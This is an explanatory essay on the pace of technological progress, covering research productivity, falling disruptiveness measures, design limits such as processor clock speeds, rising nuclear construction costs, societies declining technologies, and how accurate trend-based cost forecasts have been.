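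Another reply is that the gains come late. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. Computers may have needed a similar delay, but people could use this argument to explain away any number of disappointing years.

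Even if Gordon is right about the whole economy, a single technology can improve much faster, as English pistols did before 1600. Chip density kept doubling every two years through the decades of slow economic growth after 1970.

Growth since the 1950s may also have drawn on sources that will run out. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an estimate that temporary factors account for 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth. These include longer schooling and a rising share of people working in research, neither of which can increase forever. But the same post also mentions a large pool of potential researchers, including talented people in China and India and women everywhere, who never had the chance to enter the field.

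### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk seemed to confirm the pessimists' view with different data. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, they studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and asked whether each new work replaced the ones it built on. Their measure, the CD index, uses later citations:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

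A paper's score is the number of later works that cite it but none of its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total number that cite the paper, its references or both. If ten later works cite only the paper, four cite both and six cite only its references, the score is (10 − 4) / 20, or 0.3. A score of 1 means that all of these later works cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 80 to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

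Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, trace most of this decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score from the published charts of score distributions, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them from the averages too, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

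They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that were recorded as having no references. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did have references in the original documents. Databases made this error less often over time, so the average score fell as the records improved.

Another of their tests is harder to dismiss. They shuffled the citations at random but kept each work's number of references and number of later citations the same. The shuffled data showed nearly the same decline, even though no researcher had chosen those citations.

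Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after the faulty records are removed, and that the main database Holst and colleagues used has more of these errors than their own. Either way, the original headline figures of about 90% look unreliable. Patents are closer to tools than papers are, and both sides find at least some decline for patents.

Even a real fall in disruptiveness would not show that tools were improving more slowly. Engineers who refine an existing technique tend to cite the earlier work, which lowers their disruptiveness score. Most of the improvement in gas lamps came from such refinement.

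### Plenty of ideas, less growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, accept that research effort has grown while the economy has not sped up, but dispute the usual explanation. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and split the path from research to growth into two steps. In the first, from research to patents, they found no general decline, and the average number of patents per unit of research input rose. In the second, from patents to growth, firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. However, after allowing for patents, firms' growth fell.

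Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. A better machine raises a country's productivity only when customers switch to it. If they switch more slowly than they used to, growth can fall even if inventors find improvements as easily as ever.

The argument is weakest where it uses patents to count ideas, because patents per researcher can rise when companies file more patents for the same work. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence against this, since many more trivial patents should have weakened it. But that link comes from comparing firms with each other, and a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, which adds little to the economy.

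The dispute also matters much less for chips and corn than for the economy. Bloom and colleagues measured transistors per chip and bushels per acre directly, and difficulty selling chips would not explain why doubling their density came to take 18 times the effort. Fort and colleagues therefore cast doubt on the economy's β of about 3 but little doubt on the 0.2 for chips.

### Fewer people, fewer researchers

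Research effort might even shrink. Women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 of 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. He asks what happens in a growth model like the one above if the population, and with it the number of researchers, shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

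He concludes that living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero, which he calls the Empty Planet result. If income per person initially grows by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income levels off at only 60 to 90% above its present level. In an older type of model, in which ideas don't get harder to find, income would still level off, but at 170% above its present level.

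This is because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of further research. If the population declines by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of research at today's level. A constant population would do that much in a century and then continue, so its technology would keep improving without limit, though ever more slowly.

Over a forecaster's usual horizon, however, the two cases are hard to tell apart. With β = 3 and starting growth of 1%, income after 50 years would be 36% higher with a constant population and 30% higher with a shrinking one, compared with 65% higher if growth had stayed at 1%. Even in the shrinking case, most of the shortfall arises because effort stops growing, and only a little because it declines.

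The model extrapolates today's birth rates far into the future, which is itself a trend forecast. Jones acknowledges that groups with large families could become a larger share of the population and reverse the decline. Governments could also encourage larger families, although in his model they can act too late for this to work. Discussing the paper, Kortum (2022), another growth economist, asked how much anyone should mind if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times richer than people today.

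### Research effort that can be manufactured

All these results depend on the assumption that only people supply research effort. They would change if technology could supply it too, because S would then rise along with A.

Suppose machines did all the research on chips, and doubling chip performance doubled the amount of research the machines could do. Each doubling would make further gains about 15% harder to find but also double the research effort, so the rate of improvement would rise by 74%. If β were 3, as in the economy as a whole, each doubling would make gains eight times harder to find while only doubling the effort, so the rate would fall to a quarter. AI systems that do AI research are the obvious candidate for such a loop. Whether it speeds up or slows down depends on the β of AI research and on how much of the work the machines can do.

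Something similar has happened before. The loop between population and ideas that Kremer described kept speeding up growth until people began to have fewer children as they became richer.

AI systems that do research would help most if Bloom and colleagues are right that growth is held back because each researcher achieves less than before. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, points out that the remedy would then be to add more researchers. If Fort and colleagues are right instead, the obstacle is getting inventions to customers, and a million extra researchers could produce many more patents without making the economy grow much faster.

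## Why do particular technologies stop improving?

When improvements only get harder to find, progress slows but never quite stops. Some technologies do stop improving, at least on the measure people were watching. Engineers may reach a limit of the design, buyers may not want the next step at its price, or the technology may get more expensive as people build more of it. A graph alone rarely shows which of these has happened. Forecasters need to know because a new design can overcome a design limit, while a lack of buyers can last even when engineers know exactly what to build.

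### A design limit: the processor clock

A processor works through its instructions in time with a clock, and for decades the simplest way to make a computer faster was to speed up the clock. Intel's 486 ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, an increase of about 40% a year. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, compared with the more than 1,000 gigahertz that 40% annual growth would have produced. Growth since 2004 had averaged 2.5% a year.

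The old rate depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. The power a transistor uses as it switches is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, C falls by a factor of 1.4. They can lower V by the same factor and raise f by the same factor, and each transistor then uses half as much power. Twice as many fit on the chip, so the whole chip uses no more power than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

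It works only if the voltage keeps falling. The table shows what one round of shrinking does to a chip of fixed size.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Clock frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.7× |
| Power of the whole chip | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

The power a chip uses becomes heat. If the voltage stayed fixed while the clock got faster, five rounds of shrinking would make the chip give off 32 times as much heat from the same area.

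In the mid-2000s, transistor voltage stopped falling. A transistor is a switch, and lowering the voltage at which it turns on makes it leak more current when it is off, roughly ten times more for each tenth of a volt. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) gives the two limits as about 1 volt and an insulating layer less than seven atoms thick, through which current escaped. Chipmakers changed the insulating material in 2007, but clock speeds did not return to their earlier rate of growth.

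Designers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used the extra ones to build several processors, or cores, on each chip. Within limits, a slower core can run at a lower voltage, and its power use then falls with roughly the cube of its speed. Two cores at 80% of full speed therefore use about as much power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02) but can do 1.6 times as much work.

This helps only with work that programmers can divide. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 16 cores speed it up 6.4 times, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold. In *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues warned that the failure of Dennard scaling might soon limit the number of useful cores too. This is because even at the same clock speed, a chip with twice as many transistors uses 40% more power if they all work at once,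 as the last column of the table shows.

A forecaster who extended the trend in clock speed in 2004 would have been wrong within a couple of years, although the trend in transistors per chip continued for at least another decade. The limit on clock speed applies only to chips of the usual design, cooled in ways that ordinary buyers will pay for. In 2023 an enthusiast got an Intel chip past 9 gigahertz by cooling it with liquid helium.

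### Too little benefit: the airspeed record

On 28 July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at 3,530 kilometres an hour. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to both a lack of will and a technical ceiling, arguing that ramjets max out at around 3,500 kilometres an hour.

The claim about ramjets is wrong. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. In the 1950s, one powered the Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed test vehicle, to more than 4,000 kilometres an hour. The SR-71's pilots had to keep the air entering its engines below 427°C, but that limit applied to that aircraft's engines, which were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed.

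An aircraft had also flown twice as fast nine years earlier. In October 1967 the X-15, a piloted rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA used for research, reached 7,274 kilometres an hour. It does not hold the official record because a bomber carried it into the air and it burned rocket fuel.

| Kind of aircraft | Example | Year | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Typical jet today | 2026 | About 900 |
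| Supersonic airliner | Concorde | From 1976 | About 2,180 |
| Crewed jet that takes off by itself | SR-71 | 1976 | 3,530 |
| Crewed rocket plane | X-15 | 1967 | 7,274 |
| Uncrewed jet | X-43A | 2004 | About 11,000 |

Airspeed stopped improving in 1967, 1976 or 2004, depending on which aircraft count. The top speed available to passengers fell when Concorde retired in 2003.

The X-15 and X-43A show that the laws of physics don't limit aircraft to 3,530 kilometres an hour. The X-15's engine ran for only about two minutes and the X-43A's for about ten seconds, so they don't show that a practical aircraft could have flown as fast as they did. Governments wanted fast spy planes to photograph other countries without being shot down, and satellites took over much of that job. Airlines wanted cheap seats. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that the average new airliner of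 2014 burned about 45% less fuel for the same work as its 1968 equivalent, an improvement of 1.3% a year.

### Rising cost: nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors in the United States got more expensive as builders gained experience, although under Wright's law they should have become cheaper. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much, a rise of about 25% a year.

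*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that each doubling of total capacity multiplied the cost per kilowatt by 2.15. Three doublings at that rate raise the cost tenfold, while three doublings on Theodore Wright's curve for aircraft roughly halve the cost of a plane. A switch to more expensive designs could have caused the increase, so the study also looked separately at the four designs that American utilities built most. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

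Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, rather than from the reactor. A big reason was that the rules kept changing. According to the Institute for Progress, the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New rules often applied to half-built plants, so crews tore out finished work. In a 1980 survey, building workers lost 11 hours a week to waiting for tools and materials, eight to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly six to redoing work. Some of the rules were overdue. Nobody had considered earthquakes when designing nuclear plants until a company proposed one near the San Andreas fault.

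In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs, about the whole increase, to safety oversight. More detailed studies support a smaller share. One study cited by the Institute for Progress found that regulation raised costs by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute at least 30% of the later rise to regulation.

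*The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012) estimates that reactor costs rose even in France, which was well placed to avoid most of these problems. A single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in standard series under stable rules and with almost no effective opposition.

| Series | Reactors | Typical size (megawatts) | Average construction time (months) | Cost per kilowatt (1998 francs) |
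|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,330 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

EDF began with an American design and then moved to larger, more French ones, including the entirely new N4. Grubler thinks these changes explain most of the increase. He doubts that safety improvements mattered much, since the designers' main aims were bigger plants, more French equipment and technological prestige.

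Grubler had to infer the cost of each reactor from yearly spending totals. In *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) recalculated the rise using figures the French state auditor published in 2012. They found that the last reactor cost only 1.5 times as much as the first. They also found that costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same type, which supports the case for standard designs, but that safer reactors cost more.

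In 2016, Jessica Lovering and two colleagues studied the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of their study by the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where two of them worked, calls the United States an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell continuously in South Korea, where a single company designs, builds and runs the plants. Lovering and her colleagues therefore concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

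Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, raised several objections:

* Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion overnight and its owner borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly. The plant costs $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $8.2 billion if it takes twelve.
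* The French auditor had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.
* South Korea was the only country where costs clearly fell after the early years, and its figures came from the utility itself, without an independent audit.
* The early American reactors that made the trend look better were small demonstration plants, too different from later ones to be comparable.

The point about interest is strong, because plants that took longer to build also tended to cost more. The missing €10 billion would change the trend only if it went mostly to the later plants, since adding the same percentage to every French reactor would still leave the last one 1.5 times as expensive as the first. Grubler was also defending his own earlier estimate. The two sides largely agree that costs rose in most countries, but they dispute by how much and whether the increase was avoidable.

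China is a better counterexample than South Korea. Liu, He and colleagues found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (2025) that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They credit stable rules, cheap state finance and a long effort to replace imported parts with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much. These are overnight costs too, but China builds a reactor in five or six years, so interest adds less than it does elsewhere.

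Western builders have not repeated this. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than twice the planned time and money (nuclear-news, *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant*, 2026). France's Flamanville 3 reached full power in December 2025, 12 years late and at seven times its original budget (Delo, *EDF je evropsko jedrsko upanje*). The estimated cost of the next six French reactors has already risen from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion (nuclear-news, *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, France's auditor warns*, 2026), and construction is not due to start until 2027.

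High costs can also sustain themselves. Korzekwa points out that when a country stops building reactors, its engineers stop learning how to build them cheaply, which makes the next reactor harder to justify. Nails, by contrast, became more expensive partly because their materials did.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

A technology that has reached its limit can still be part of a longer trend. Suppose engineers invent a new generation of some machine every ten years. Each generation's performance follows an S-curve, and its limit is ten times that of the generation before.

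| Year | First generation (ceiling 10) | Second (ceiling 100) | Third (ceiling 1,000) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.7 | Under 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 924 |

The best available machine improves tenfold every ten years, or 26% a year, although every generation stalls. A forecaster who looked only at the first generation in year 15 would correctly predict that it had little room left to improve, but would badly underestimate the machines of year 30. She might also dismiss the second generation, which was still slightly worse than the first.

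The long trend depends on the next generation arriving in time, as it did for British lighting. If the third generation came ten years late, the best machine in year 35 would score 100 instead of 924. S-curves fitted to AI data have the same uncertainty, because they are based on current methods and can't include a method nobody has invented yet.

Real technologies improve less regularly than this example. In the 1980s the consultant Richard Foster popularised the S-curve as a guide for managers, who were supposed to watch for the flattening and switch to a newer technology in time. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) by tracing the performance of 14 technologies in four markets (computer memory, displays, desktop printers and data transfer). Most improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no progress followed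 by sudden jumps, rather than along a single S-curve. Some new technologies were better than the old ones from the start, and rival technologies could overtake each other more than once.

This pattern comes partly from how progress is measured. A series that tracks the best product on sale rises only when somebody sells a better one, so it always moves in steps. But this alone would not produce steps of such uneven length. A manager who assumed every flat stretch was the top of an S-curve would have abandoned some technologies just before they improved sharply.

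AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found that other technologies also differ widely in how steadily they improve. The longest bridge span jumped eight times by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress, and four of those jumps were worth over a century. Particle accelerators never made such a jump. Although the group was looking for jumps, its examples show that several years without progress are weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, especially if its past progress was uneven.

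### Have societies chosen to stop?

People sometimes hold back a technology they could build and profit from. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. The airspeed record is not such a case, because hardly anyone stood to gain from breaking it.

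Korzekwa summarises the project's first three case studies, by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, which include nuclear power and human challenge trials. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first for COVID-19 only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

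The third is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists discouraged even small experiments, so opponents could object that nobody had shown it to be safe. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo with a 2006 paper, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold within two years.

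These figures are rough. Korzekwa says the main weakness of the cases is that the benefits of geoengineering or faster vaccines would have gone to everybody, so it isn't clear that any company or government was giving up much. The older cases have other complications.

**Supersonic flight.** In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of sonic booms. In a 1964 test, residents of Oklahoma City endured more than 1,200 booms in six months, and about a quarter of those surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. The ban exempted military aircraft and did not prohibit research. It lasted half a century. In early 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban and replace it with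 a noise standard.

**Human cloning.** Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has produced one. But there was little temptation to try, because few people wanted a clone and the risks to the child and its mother would have been severe. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. The temptation to edit babies' genes was stronger, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the taboo against it, announcing the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

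**Biological weapons.** The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they were unreliable and it already had nuclear weapons. A 1972 treaty banned them worldwide but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The treaty may well have discouraged other countries, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most.

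**Guns in Japan.** In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan had given up an advanced weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them on a huge scale. Under the Tokugawa rulers, who unified the country around 1600, the government restricted gunmaking and the samurai returned to their swords. Historians have since rejected much of this account. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell showed that guns remained common and that farmers used large numbers of them against animals that damaged their crops. Gun design did stagnate for two centuries, but peace is a simpler explanation than a change in attitude toward guns. It also fits Hoffman's argument that rulers improve weapons while they have rivals to fight. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly.

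### What the lasting restraints had in common

Restraint lasted longest where people had little need for the technology. Countries with nuclear weapons could manage without anthrax, Japan's rulers had no wars to fight, and few people needed to clone a child. Restraint weakened where the benefits grew, as with nuclear power, now that governments want secure energy supplies and technology companies want electricity for their data centres. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) reports that Belgium's parliament scrapped its ban on new reactors in May 2025, and that the lower house of Italy's parliament voted in June 2026 for a law that would let the country return to nuclear power.

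It also helped if violations were easy for others to see. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station or a sonic boom, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for years. This is one reason for caution in applying these cases to the 2026 proposals to slow AI. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. He also expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could of nuclear power or geoengineering.

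Enforcement was more reliable when the people making the decisions did not share in the profits. Korzekwa argues that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and rarely suffer for refusing something useful. They therefore have reason to refuse even when the benefits run to billions of dollars. Scientists had similar power over geoengineering and cloning while those fields were small, because a researcher who broke the taboo risked losing funding and colleagues' respect.

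Most of these restraints also applied to a particular use and left the rest of the field free to develop. Biologists kept cloning animals, and aircraft makers kept studying quieter supersonic designs. Such a ban can delay a capability for decades while the knowledge it needs accumulates elsewhere, so a forecaster should not assume that the technology will resume from where it stopped.

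## How accurate are forecasts that extend a technology's trend?

Extending a technology's trend means ignoring design limits, satisfied customers, new regulations and every other reason it might stop improving. Researchers can test how well this works with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at a past date and checked against what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made thousands of hindcasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. The errors were often large, but they grew in a regular way as the forecasts reached further ahead, so forecasters can estimate in advance how wrong they are likely to be.

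### A random walk with a drift

The obvious way to extend a trend is to draw the best-fitting line through the logarithm of past costs and continue it. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The noise is a random shock whose typical size differs between technologies. For solar modules (the panels alone, without installation), the estimated drift is −0.10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. The price therefore falls by about 9.5% in an average year, but the noise is large enough that it should still rise in about one year in four.

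The two methods differ most after a shock. Suppose a silicon shortage pushes the price of solar modules 20% above its trend line. A forecaster who extends the trend line expects the price to drop back to it. One who uses a random walk treats the shock as permanent, so she starts from the higher price and expects it to fall at the usual yearly rate. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

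They estimate the drift from only the first and last costs in the period they use, so the estimate is as sensitive to the choice of dates as any annual improvement rate.

### 8,212 forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen steadily enough to rule out chance. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, and only four are computer hardware. The data for many of the 39 come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book.

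For each technology, they estimated the drift from six years of costs, which contain five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the series. They then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process. A series of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, and the 53 series together yielded 8,212. The main results use the 6,391 forecasts of 20 years or less.

This method gives long series much more weight than short ones. The 79-year series for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 possible forecasts, about a third, compared with 528 for transistors. But the results hardly changed when Farmer and Lafond weighted every technology equally or dropped a random half of the technologies.

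### Why the errors grow

In the simplest version of the model, the expected size of the error is

squared error in log cost = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift. A forecaster who gets the drift wrong by one percentage point is out by about one point after a year and about 20 after 20 years. The two terms are equal when she looks as far ahead as her record goes back. Beyond that, the misjudged drift does more damage than the shocks.

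The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because bad years tend to follow bad years. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share θ of each year's shock recur in the following year. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years. They chose 0.63 for that reason, so the good fit is partly by design, although there was no guarantee that any single value would fit all 20 horizons. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gives a θ of only about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small.

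With θ included, the formula becomes

squared error = K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

The table applies it to a technology as noisy as solar modules. An error of 2× means that, about a third of the time, the actual cost will be more than double or less than half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Error with 5 past changes | Error with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
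| 5 | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| 10 | 2.9× | 2.1× |
| 20 | 7.1× | 3.2× |

When Farmer and Lafond based their forecasts on longer records, of up to 16 past changes, their errors shrank by about as much as the formula predicts. This is some of the best evidence that trends tend to keep their rate, because old data would have made the forecasts worse if rates of improvement had changed often. But the evidence covers only decades, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable assumption only over 50 years or less, because computing sped up over longer periods. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but their longest forecasts were slightly too optimistic.

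Dividing an error in cost by the drift converts it to an error in date. For a forecast ten years ahead based on 33 past changes, the typical error for solar modules equals about seven years of progress. Transistor costs are noisier, with a K of 0.24, so their typical error is larger, at 3.2×. But their drift is −0.50, so that error equals only about two years and four months of progress. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the cost of a fast-improving technology and still be nearly right about the date.

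### Solar modules in 2030

In 2013 a watt of solar module capacity cost $0.82, down from about $1,910 in 1956 in the same money. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price in 2030 and found a chance of roughly 5% that it would be no lower than in 2013. The calculation has three steps:

1. Seventeen years at a drift of −0.10 add up to −1.7, which gives a median price of $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or 15 cents.
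2. With K = 0.15, θ = 0.63, m = 33 and τ = 17, the standard deviation of the error is 1.03.
3. For the price not to fall at all, the error would have to cancel the whole 1.7. That is 1.65 standard deviations, which has a probability of 5%.

If bad years did not tend to follow bad years (θ = 0), the answer would be 1.3%.

The price of solar modules has already fallen a long way. By late 2024, ordinary Chinese modules sold for export at about 10 cents a watt, or between 7 and 8 cents in 2013 money. The price would have to rise about tenfold from there to return to its 2013 level by 2030.

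The forecast therefore correctly predicted that prices would fall but underestimated how fast. The same method gives a median of 27 cents a watt for 2024, and only about a 5% chance of a price as low as the Chinese one. That comparison probably exaggerates the error, because Chinese manufacturers had built far more factories than they needed and many were selling at a loss, while American buyers paid much more because of tariffs. A price of 20 cents a watt would have been within one standard deviation of the forecast.

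An earlier forecast was instead too optimistic. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) extended a trend line from 1977–2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. In 2020 the investment bank Lazard put the unsubsidised cost in the United States at 15 to 23 cents. Modules had become cheap, but American households were mostly paying for installation, permits and sales. A component's price trend is a poor guide to the price of the whole system once the component makes up a small part of the total cost.

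### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies that had improved. They started with 66 and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol, refined sugar, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. The base rate of improvement is therefore 100% in the sample they tested, but 80% (53 of 66) in the full set.

However, few of the 13 clearly got worse. The average cost change was negative for 64 of the 66 technologies, and only nuclear electricity's cost rose sharply, by about 14% a year. Most of the others improved, but too slowly or unevenly to pass the test. For example, American milk and corn both improved by about 2% a year, but milk improved steadily while corn fluctuated with a standard deviation of 17%. The next table uses the formula above, again with 33 past changes, to show how much this difference matters.

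| Technology | Drift | Noise (K) | Chance of no improvement after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | Under 0.1% |
| Milk, United States | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | −0.04 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 8% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 30% |
| Corn, United States | −0.02 | 0.17 | 40% |

A more serious problem is that Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide which technologies to drop, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. A technology that got cheaper for 15 years and then more expensive for 15 might show no significant fall overall and be dropped from the test, even though trend forecasters get such cases wrong. The published errors are therefore probably smaller than those a forecaster would make after picking a technology because it has been improving so far.

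The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either; they were chosen mainly because data existed for them. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 51 of the 53 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and warn that the database came from cost curves in published research.

### Rates for technologies nobody has measured

Most technologies have no cost series, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents instead in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They sorted almost the whole American patent system into 1,757 technology domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They then estimated each domain's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the network of citations between patents.

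The estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, with a mean of 19%, and 83% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* describes a later version of the estimates, in which the slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal. Most of the domains that improve faster than computer chips are software. Domains with more patents do not reliably improve faster.

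These rates are much higher than those of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, half of which got cheaper by about 7% a year or less. One reason is that patents lean towards electronics and software, while the cost database leans towards bulk chemicals. Another is that a product's performance can improve much faster than its price falls.

The patent estimates help show how unusual a rate of improvement like that of computer chips is, but they are weak evidence about whether technologies improve at all. Although no domain has an estimated rate below zero, the method's link between citations and improvement comes from 30 domains whose rates researchers could measure because people kept improving those technologies.

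### Time or production?

Farmer and Lafond's model is a version of the generalised Moore's law, the finding that a technology's unit cost tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage a year. The main alternative is Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues compared six such formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's formula, which combined the two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

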